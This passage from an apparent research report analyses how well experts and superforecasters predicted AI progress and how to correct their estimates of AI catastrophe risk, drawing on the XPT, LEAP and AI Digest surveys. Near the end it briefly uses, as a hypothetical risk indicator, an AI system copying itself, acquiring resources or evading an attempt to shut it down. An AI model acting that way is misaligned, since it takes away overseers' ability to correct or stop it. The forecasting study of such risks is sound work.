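Under these assumptions, 38 questions are enough to show that a strong connection is unlikely, but not to rule out a moderate one in either direction. The XPT's evidence is probably weaker than the second row indicates, because each participant answered only some of the shorter-run questions. The AI questions were also related, so a person who happened to expect rapid progress scored better on several at once.

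The participants' similar ability weakens the correlation further. Superforecasters had already passed a test of accuracy, and the experts were about as accurate. When people in a sample are similarly skilled, differences in skill can't explain much, even if they would matter in a more varied group.

Better measurement might not help much. Even if the true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about extinction were 0.3, skill would account for only 9% of the variation in those beliefs. That would justify small changes to how much weight each expert gets, and the weights would still depend on the same noisy scores.

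Another possible explanation for the null result is that the XPT participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-run forecasts. Two people who give the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same score, whatever they believe about 2100, so more questions of the same kind would not rule this explanation out.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several concern AI and its effects on the economy, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, solar and wind power, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

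The two groups clearly disagree on at least one of them, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, an analyst who started out trusting both groups equally should give the experts nine times as much weight as the superforecasters, based on this question alone. If he doesn't, the superforecasters should get only 1.09 times as much weight as the experts, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

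Extra questions alone would improve the measurement of skill only slowly. In the example above, 40 more would raise the expected correlation from 0.19 to 0.24. The longer horizon is more valuable because researchers will be able to see whether the people who were most accurate after two or three years are still ahead after eight, and whether those who do well at eight years hold different views about extinction. If the ranking changes completely between 2025 and 2030, researchers will have little reason to expect any ranking to last until 2100.

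*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. It says that extending such methods to long-horizon questions "remains an open problem". In a follow-up project, Karger's team brought together 22 people who were very worried about AI or very sceptical of the danger, with estimates of about 25% and 0.1% respectively. The participants considered many questions that would resolve by 2030. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that they expected the most useful one to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

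### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring judges people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, so they can be scored before the outcome is known. In its standard form, organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and pay each team for predicting the other's median answer. A team can learn within days how well it predicted the other's forecast for 2100.

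The method depends on a game theory argument. Tetlock and two co-authors reason that if teams can't collude or get away with lazy guesses, their best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer they can, because the thoughtful people on the other team will do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on the method, describes accuracy as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they must match one another without communicating.

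But there are possible Schelling points besides accuracy. If everyone expects everyone else to answer 50%, each person earns the most by answering 50%. The organisers have to design the rules so that such alternatives are impractical. This was difficult in the XPT because participants spent months discussing the questions and saw other teams' forecasts, which gave them plenty of information about what the others would say, whether or not it was right.

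The rule can also discourage people from using what they know. Suppose an expert estimates the risk at 20% based on evidence that no one else has seen, and expects everyone else to say 2%. If the expert can't share the evidence convincingly, answering 2% earns the largest reward.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reported the encouraging experiment described earlier, in which people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy. The first group also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).

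However, participants in the experiment had to predict the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, not those of a team that was also predicting theirs. The questions were also of a type that superforecasters usually answer accurately, and people who predict an accurate group well will be accurate themselves. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' answers about extinction are accurate, so predicting them well may only reproduce their mistakes.

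### Agreement is not accuracy

In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave much lower estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 than those who were worst. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth gave 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the lower estimates, because people who can predict what their opponents will say probably understand their opponents' arguments. Clancy also thinks many of the experts are pessimists by temperament, since the participants most worried about AI were also more worried about risks that should have little to do with it. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the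 least worried third gave 0.01%. This difference could also mean that the less worried group is too optimistic, but Clancy considers that less likely, because pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic lose points until they correct themselves.

Clancy's third reason is experts' past accuracy, but there was little evidence for it in 2023. In one project, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. The experts did not necessarily exaggerate, because if attacks are independent and 2.75 was the right expectation, there was still about a 24% chance of one or none.

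Overall, Clancy gives about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts. Weighting the two groups' estimates of AI extinction by those odds would give about 1.0%. The XPT's results on AI benchmarks, which came out two years later, favour the experts, and weights based on them would give between 2.2% and 3.0%.

People who predicted others' forecasts well may have given lower estimates without understanding the risk any better. People tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do, so those whose views are far from the median will tend to misjudge it. Most superforecasters gave estimates close to zero, so anyone far from their median in percentage points had to be above it. High estimates would then go with poor predictions of others even if the high estimates were correct. As this explanation implies, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers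 in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), did not find a similar divide. Respondents' accuracy at predicting other experts' answers had little to do with most of their own beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. The better predictors did, however, tend to expect the number of digital minds to grow faster. The survey measured accuracy with just two questions, so measurement error could have weakened other correlations enough to hide them.

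Superforecasters' forecasts for the mathematics olympiad show that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who predicted that the others would give AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal result would have earned nearly the full reward, even though AI later achieved one. A superforecaster who expected the gold medal and assumed the others did too would have scored badly.

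## What nearer AI milestones show about forecasters' errors

The XPT's record on AI rests on four results, and a single surprise about the pace of research may explain all four. A correction specific to AI therefore requires more forecasts of AI progress with known outcomes. Surveys since 2016 provide some, but they cover different people, questions and periods, and the forecasters did not all make the same mistake.

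### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace surveyed leading AI scientists by email, and 352 of them responded. Her questions included when AI would fold laundry, write high school essays and beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and whether it would kill all humans. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits these experts with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did.

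That verdict is hard to turn into a correction because the researchers surveyed gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. An analyst could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same group by scoring the year answers instead of the probability answers.

Forecasts in a December 2024 survey were much less accurate. Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

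The 28-year error may overstate how wrong the researchers were, because a median date doesn't show how likely they thought an early solution was. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Under that assumption, the outcome was about as surprising to them as to the top forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave a 5% chance for that year. One such event is evidence of a bias, but it can't show how large the bias is.

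### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, most heard about it through social media or the site's newsletter, so they were a self-selected group, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which made them far more worried about AI than most of the XPT's participants.

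The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column divides the rise they forecast by the rise that occurred, so 100% would be exactly right.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
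| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. About a third of respondents answered before then, so their forecasts started from lower scores on some benchmarks.

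The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Respondents expected rapid progress on SWE-Bench Verified partly because companies train models specifically to do well on it.

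The largest underestimate concerned revenue. The survey's starting figure was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the shortfall.

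The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. If the ratings were independent, the forecasts imply about a 12% chance of all three increases, so the result is only weak evidence that respondents underestimated the dangers.

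Epoch AI attributes the low 30% forecast mainly to biology. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and they appear to have been right. But OpenAI would also raise the rating if a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents did not expect this. Epoch AI adds that another 2025 study found that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

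Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so accurate benchmark forecasts were equally compatible with later dates. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think high scores are weak evidence of when AI will do every job. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the benchmark forecasts were about right, and that a naive reading of this would put AI on course for human-level intelligence in 2030, the group's median date.

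### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

LEAP's panel is closer to the kind of expert group governments consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. Most of the questions concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have formally resolved, but AI progress has already exceeded several of the forecasts.

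| Question | Forecast | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% (median expert) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | 2026 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (median expert) | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | 4% (most panellists) | End of 2025 | 5.7% |

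METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, would give a model a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success if it completed four out of five software tasks that take a human expert about that long. In April 2026, when the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast that the figure would reach 3.1 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a new model nearly reached that forecast while the survey was still open.

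The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the forecast was off by about three problems. But Todd gives a later score of 53%, which is harder to explain by the test's small size.

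The error in the forecast about work may come from the data rather than the forecasters. Panellists saw an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of US working hours in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant they expected the share to double. A later version of the same research put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% result belongs to this revised series, the share rose to only about 1.4 times its starting value, and panellists overestimated its growth.

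Todd also took part in the panel and reported the results of five personal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within Todd's stated intervals, and the other two showed much faster progress than Todd expected. LEAP asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, and half of all outcomes should fall between them. If Todd means those intervals, three out of five is typical for a calibrated forecaster. The two misses are also weak evidence that Todd tends to underestimate progress, since two misses would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

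### A problem solved too late for its deadline

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later, which suggests all three forecasts were too low.

The 10% forecast will nevertheless count as too high. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Since OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026, the question about 2027 will resolve "no". Even the question about 2030 could resolve "no". The institute took more than seven years to recognize the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier one it has accepted.

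Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His Brier score on the 2027 question will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert. A correction fitted to this result would lower the experts' forecasts, even though they had underestimated the mathematics.

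The panellists' written reasons are better evidence than the score. Panellists who gave low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not achieve. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one. A rival company solved it after 20 months. The doubters were partly right about the need for human ideas, since Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team and another AI-assisted team both relied heavily on a new strategy from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

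An analyst must decide whether to fit the correction to official resolutions or to what the questions were meant to measure. Official resolutions are harder to manipulate, but they mix errors about AI with errors about how prize committees would rule. Analysts who choose their own criteria after the event can produce the bias they expect to find.

### Forecasters who expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years, made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached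 only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than predicted.

The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions within categories first, but averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on METR's time horizon was 4% faster than predicted when measured against the curve the forecasting model implied, but 34% slower against the published curve, which contained an error.

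A scenario also differs from a median forecast. Todd notes that *AI 2027* describes what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and that this was faster than their median forecast. If delays can be much longer than any possible speed-up, the most likely date comes before the median, so a calibrated forecaster should expect progress to be slower than the scenario more often than not.

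Famous predictions look even worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five and judged four wrong, all because they expected too much of AI. These four included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this list can't show how wrong a typical expert is.

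### Is AI a forecasting anomaly?

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail for AI. As evidence, Alexander cites Todd's long list of forecasts that proved too low. Besides the LEAP examples, Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July.

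Todd thinks company leaders' predictions were closer to the truth. Someone who assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. That adjustment is itself a simple correction, based on an informal reading of one period.

Alexander also reports that some experts see no problem, and parts of the record support them. The AI Digest respondents, who may have followed AI more closely than most superforecasters, were nearly right about benchmarks in 2025. Forecasters also correctly expected no large effects from AI on GDP or employment so far.

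A run of low forecasts can also come from sensible reasoning about one uncertain trend. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between what the old and new paces implied. Suppose a benchmark would reach 40% at the old pace and 80% at the new one. Someone who thinks the two paces equally likely might forecast 60% and will be 20 points off either way. Everyone who reasons this way will miss in the same direction on every benchmark that follows the trend, so they will all look biased afterwards, although none of them could have known which way to adjust.

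This explanation becomes weaker each time forecasters err in the same direction. The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress in 2022, before the 2024 speed-up, and LEAP's participants did the same in 2025 and 2026. But these are only a few periods, and the later forecasts depended on the same technology as the earlier ones. The evidence suggests that panels like these underestimate technical progress, but it is too limited to predict the size of their next error.

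### Questions that can resolve early only as "yes"

Lists like Todd's are also prone to the bias, described earlier, that comes from scoring forecasts before their deadlines. A question about whether AI will do something by 2040, for example, can resolve only as "yes" before then.

Suppose 100 different AI milestones each have a 3% chance of happening in any year, if they have not happened already. The chance that a milestone happens within 15 years is

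1 − 0.97¹⁵ = 37%

A forecaster who says 37% for each is therefore exactly right. After three years, the share that has happened is

1 − 0.97³ = 9%

About nine questions have resolved, all of them "yes", and 91 remain open. Among the resolved questions, events forecast at 37% happened 100% of the time, so a correction fitted to them would raise every forecast, although none needed to change.

The same thing happens with forecasts of numbers that can only rise. The highest score on a benchmark never falls, so a score in 2026 could show that LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was too low, but no score before 2030 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high. A list of forecasts that AI has "already beaten" can therefore contain only underestimates, however good the forecasters were. This affects the forecasts for 2030 in Todd's list and, until the end of 2026, the forecasts for that date.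 The FrontierMath miss was so large that it is still informative, but smaller early misses may not be.

The choice of questions affects how large forecasters' errors appear, as two questions about the Millennium Prize Problems on the forecasting platform Metaculus show. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) asked about a solution before July 2025. Users put the chance at 0.1%, and the question resolved "no". *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a deadline in 2070, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. It requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal and could soon resolve, far ahead of that median. Counting only the second question would then exaggerate the forecasters' error.

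### Two ways to count fairly

Counting only questions whose deadlines have passed removes the bias, but it excludes most of the AI forecasts on record. The remaining forecasts were made only about one to three years ahead.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, also makes use of the open questions. It treats an open question as evidence that the event has not happened yet. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event within T years and thinks it equally likely in every year, the forecast implies a yearly rate of

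λ = −ln(1 − p)/T

A 37% forecast over 15 years implies a rate of about 0.03. The analyst multiplies each question's rate by the number of years it has been open, stopping the clock if the event happens, and adds up the results to get the expected number of events, E. If O events have happened, the forecaster's rates should have been

m = O/E

times as high. The corrected forecast is then

q = 1 − (1 − p)^m

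Suppose 15 of the 100 milestones happen in the first three years instead of about nine. The expected number falls to 8.4 after allowing for the shorter time those 15 were open, and dividing 15 by 8.4 gives an m of about 1.8. The 37% forecasts should then have been about 56%. If the 15 events were independent, the 95% range for m is about 1.1 to 3.0, which is evidence of a bias but leaves the size of the correction uncertain. If one breakthrough caused most of the 15, the range should be much wider.

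Assuming a constant rate can also cause errors. Someone who expects most of the danger or progress in the 2030s expects few events before then, so a constant rate would make their forecasts look too high at first. LEAP partly avoids this problem because its experts give forecasts for several dates. Their forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems imply a yearly chance of about 4% up to 2030 and nearly 7% in the following decade. An analyst can check the forecasts for 2027 against these stated chances without assuming a curve.

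### Errors differ by kind of question

Even after fair counting, the direction of the errors depends on the subject. The table sorts the main results.

| Subject | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | XPT, LEAP | AI Digest, on two of five | *AI 2027* |
| Economic effects | AI companies' revenue | No large effect yet on GDP or jobs | OpenAI's valuation, in *AI 2027* |
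| Public reaction | – | – | Public concern about technology |
| Harms | AI's help with biological threats | – | AI propaganda and persuasion |

The entry on propaganda comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed them claim by claim. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would develop into agents that carry out tasks, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split between ideological camps. The split did not happen, and he now says the other two predictions were mostly wrong.

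Forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how quickly society would react to it. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on people choosing to use AI and still grew faster than almost anyone expected. The forecasts for the two kinds of harm also aren't directly comparable, because the biological ones were about what a model could help someone do and the propaganda ones were about what people would actually do with it.

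There is little evidence outside benchmarks. Each entry on public reaction and harms comes from one survey, one sentence about a study, or one person's predictions. Americans' concern about technology rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, and some of that rise could be polling noise.

The AI Digest survey shows how little a fair count can establish. The deadlines for all seven of its numerical questions have passed, and the median forecast was too low on five. A median forecast should be too low half the time, so chance alone would produce five or more low medians out of seven about 23% of the time. An analyst who fits an intercept anyway would estimate that the odds of more progress than forecast were 2.5 times what respondents implied, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 13 times.

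For illustration, multiplying the odds in the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction by 2.5 gives 7.2%, with a range of 1.5% to 28%. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, that the XPT's experts make the same errors as a different group, and that more AI progress than expected means more danger than expected. The seven questions also can't be used to estimate the slope, because every forecast in this comparison is 50%.

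### Why a correction can expire

Forecasters who learn they were wrong may change how they forecast. A correction fitted to their old forecasts will then adjust for an error they no longer make.

Suppose a group gave a 20% chance to AI milestones that really had a 33% chance. Its odds were half as high as they should have been, so doubling them would correct the error. If the group then learned about its record and began forecasting 33%, the same correction would raise an accurate forecast from 33% to 50%.

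More generally, suppose the old forecasts needed to rise by a in log-odds, and the group has since made a share s of that adjustment itself. The new forecasts are then too low by (1 − s)a, and applying the old correction would make them too high by sa. The old correction therefore brings the forecasts closer to the truth only if the group has made less than half of the adjustment.

Some forecasters have adjusted. Todd had assumed that a benchmark score that rose from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when the steady trend in AI progress implied a rise to closer to 20%. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected this mistake and stopped choosing the midpoint between two trends, and reports making better forecasts since.

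The LEAP panel has also raised its estimates of AI's impact. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. In the XPT, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. A correction based on that record would shift the superforecasters' new forecasts further towards faster progress than the experts', even though the superforecasters already expect the software milestone sooner.

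These adjustments may have been too small. The same panel's forecast of METR's time horizon was almost out of date before the survey closed. Until more results come in, an analyst who sees only that the forecasts have risen can't tell whether s is a quarter of what was needed or all of it.

It is also hard to tell whether forecasters have really changed their minds or are following a habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether they were responding to progress or continuing an old tendency to expect such AI in 15 to 25 years. The median wait fell from 45 years to 24, which suggests that they did more than repeat a fixed number. If they had still expected it in 45 years, the 2023 median would have been 2068.

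A correction fitted to the XPT's short-run forecasts is not out of date for the XPT's own estimates of extinction, because the same participants gave both in the same months of 2022. Its age becomes a problem when an analyst applies it to what experts say in 2026.

A correction can also stop working when forecasters have to predict different things. Nardo argues that forecasters built their reputations when AI's future depended mainly on technical progress, which they could predict by extending trends. It now depends increasingly on whether the United States and China negotiate, how the public responds to accidents and whether conflict over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips. The same forecasters have a worse record on politics. For example, *AI 2027* wrongly projected that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026. A correction based on their benchmark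 forecasts would not fix such errors.

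## From the date of a milestone to the chance of catastrophe

Correcting forecasts of AI progress would help to predict when very capable AI is likely to arrive, but not how dangerous it would be. An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe combines both judgements. Separating them shows how far a record of forecasting AI milestones could change the estimate.

### Arrival probability and conditional risk

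Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only once it is very capable. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

The arrival probability, P(arrival), is the chance that such AI exists before the deadline. The conditional risk, P(catastrophe | arrival), is the chance of a catastrophe if it does.

An expert could estimate a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by then and a 6% chance of extinction if it does. Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated technical progress in AI. If correcting for this raised the chance of arrival to 90%, the expert's estimate would rise to 5.4%. Even if arrival were certain, the estimate would be only 6%.

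The same correction has very different effects on two sceptics who both say 0.38%. All three people in the table are invented.

| Forecaster | Arrival probability | Conditional risk | Estimate | Estimate with arrival at 90% | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 6% | 3% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Sceptic who expects late arrival | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Sceptic who expects little danger | 95% | 0.4% | 0.38% | 0.36% | 0.4% |

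A recalibration map would make the same adjustment to both sceptics' estimates, because they give the same number. But correcting their chance of arrival to 90% would multiply one sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by nine and slightly lower the other's. To apply a correction based on milestones, an analyst therefore has to ask forecasters for both the chance of arrival and the chance of catastrophe given arrival.

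No resolved forecasting question tests estimates of the risk of catastrophe given very capable AI, because that risk concerns the decades after such AI arrives. A forecaster can have an excellent record on benchmark scores and release dates and still be wrong about that risk by a factor of ten.

The formula also leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable AI, such as a system that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. Including them adds a second term:

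P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(catastrophe | no arrival)

The more of the danger comes from weaker systems, the less the arrival date matters.

### What the XPT's participants assumed

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than the XPT's headline medians because they cover only the people who answered this later survey.

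The survey also asked how likely AGI was by 2070. The median answers were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts, according to Hadshar's overview of the tournament's AI timeline forecasts. Multiplying each group's two answers gives 0.13% and 1.2%, less than their totals of 0.225% and 2%. The remainder would have to come from futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if it arrives | Extinction if it doesn't (implied) | Total | Total if AGI by 2070 were 90% likely |
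|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.225% | 0.91% |
| AI experts | 20% | 6% | 1.0% | 2% | 5.5% |

The experts' total is about nine times the superforecasters', and it would still be about six times as high if the two groups agreed on how likely AGI is by 2070. They disagreed mainly about the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built by then. Records of past milestone forecasts can't be used to correct estimates of that risk.

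These figures are rough, because medians don't multiply exactly and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. The conditional question also asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. If they read the later question literally, being asked to assume AGI may have made little difference to their answer, and the apparent quadrupling is partly due to the wording.

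The arrival probability depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. In the survey, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than in any earlier year would arrive by 2070. In the XPT itself, however, their median date was 2060 for an AI system that passes four demanding tests, including a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it. That implies a chance of more than 50% by 2070.

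The experts' conditional risk also changed with the definition, from 6% for AI that can replace human labour to 3% for AI that produces the jump in economic output. An analyst who combined the arrival probability from one definition with the conditional risk from the other would get an estimate that nobody had given.

Forecasters' answers can also conflict with what their other forecasts imply. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* fed participants' forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will match human performance on an economically transformative task. It reports that the superforecasters' inputs give a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% they stated directly. If the risk of extinction given transformative AI is 1%, that would raise this part of their extinction estimate from 0.04% to 0.53%. The model may be wrong, and its definition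 of transformative AI differs from the survey's, but the comparison shows how much the probability of arrival could change while the conditional risk stays the same.

### How earlier arrival could change the danger

The examples so far keep the conditional risk fixed while the arrival probability rises. But AI that arrives early may be more or less dangerous than AI that arrives late.

If AGI arrives earlier, there is more time for a catastrophe before 2100. If AGI arrived in 2070 and the risk were the same every year, the superforecasters' 1% risk by 2100 would cover 30 years. If it arrived in 2030 instead, the period would be 70 years and the risk would rise to 2.3%. The extra time would matter less for the AI experts' estimate. Given AGI by 2070, their median estimate was 6% by 2100 and only 7% by 2200, so they apparently expected most of the danger soon after AGI arrived.

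Early arrival also leaves less time to make AI safe. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant in an eight-week debate who put the risk of catastrophe at 35%. Learning that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down would have led the participant to add ten percentage points, because it implied a faster timetable. But learning that the economy had grown by more than 15% in a year would have lowered the estimate to about 25%, because humanity would already have survived a year with very capable AI.

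Fast progress can also prompt people to take precautions. Six of the 11 worried participants in that debate lowered their estimates, and three of the six attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In the example of the 3% estimate, suppose early arrival prompts enough regulation to lower the conditional risk from 6% to 3.3%. The estimate stays at 3%, even though the chance of arrival has risen from 50% to 90%. If early arrival instead raises the conditional risk to 8%, the estimate becomes 7.2%.

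The LEAP panel's answers don't show which effect is stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The XPT's AI experts had given 12% without assuming rapid progress. The panels contain different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts think rapid progress is safe. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate the risk under both slow and rapid progress.

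### How much an answer could teach

Benchmarks provide little evidence about the conditional risk, so researchers have looked for more informative proxy questions. They look for events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. The proxy question asks whether an AI system will evade an attempt to shut it down by 2030. The forecaster thinks this would happen in 40% of futures that end in catastrophe and in 10% of other futures. Out of 1,000 possible futures, that gives:

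| | Event by 2030 | No event by 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No catastrophe | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

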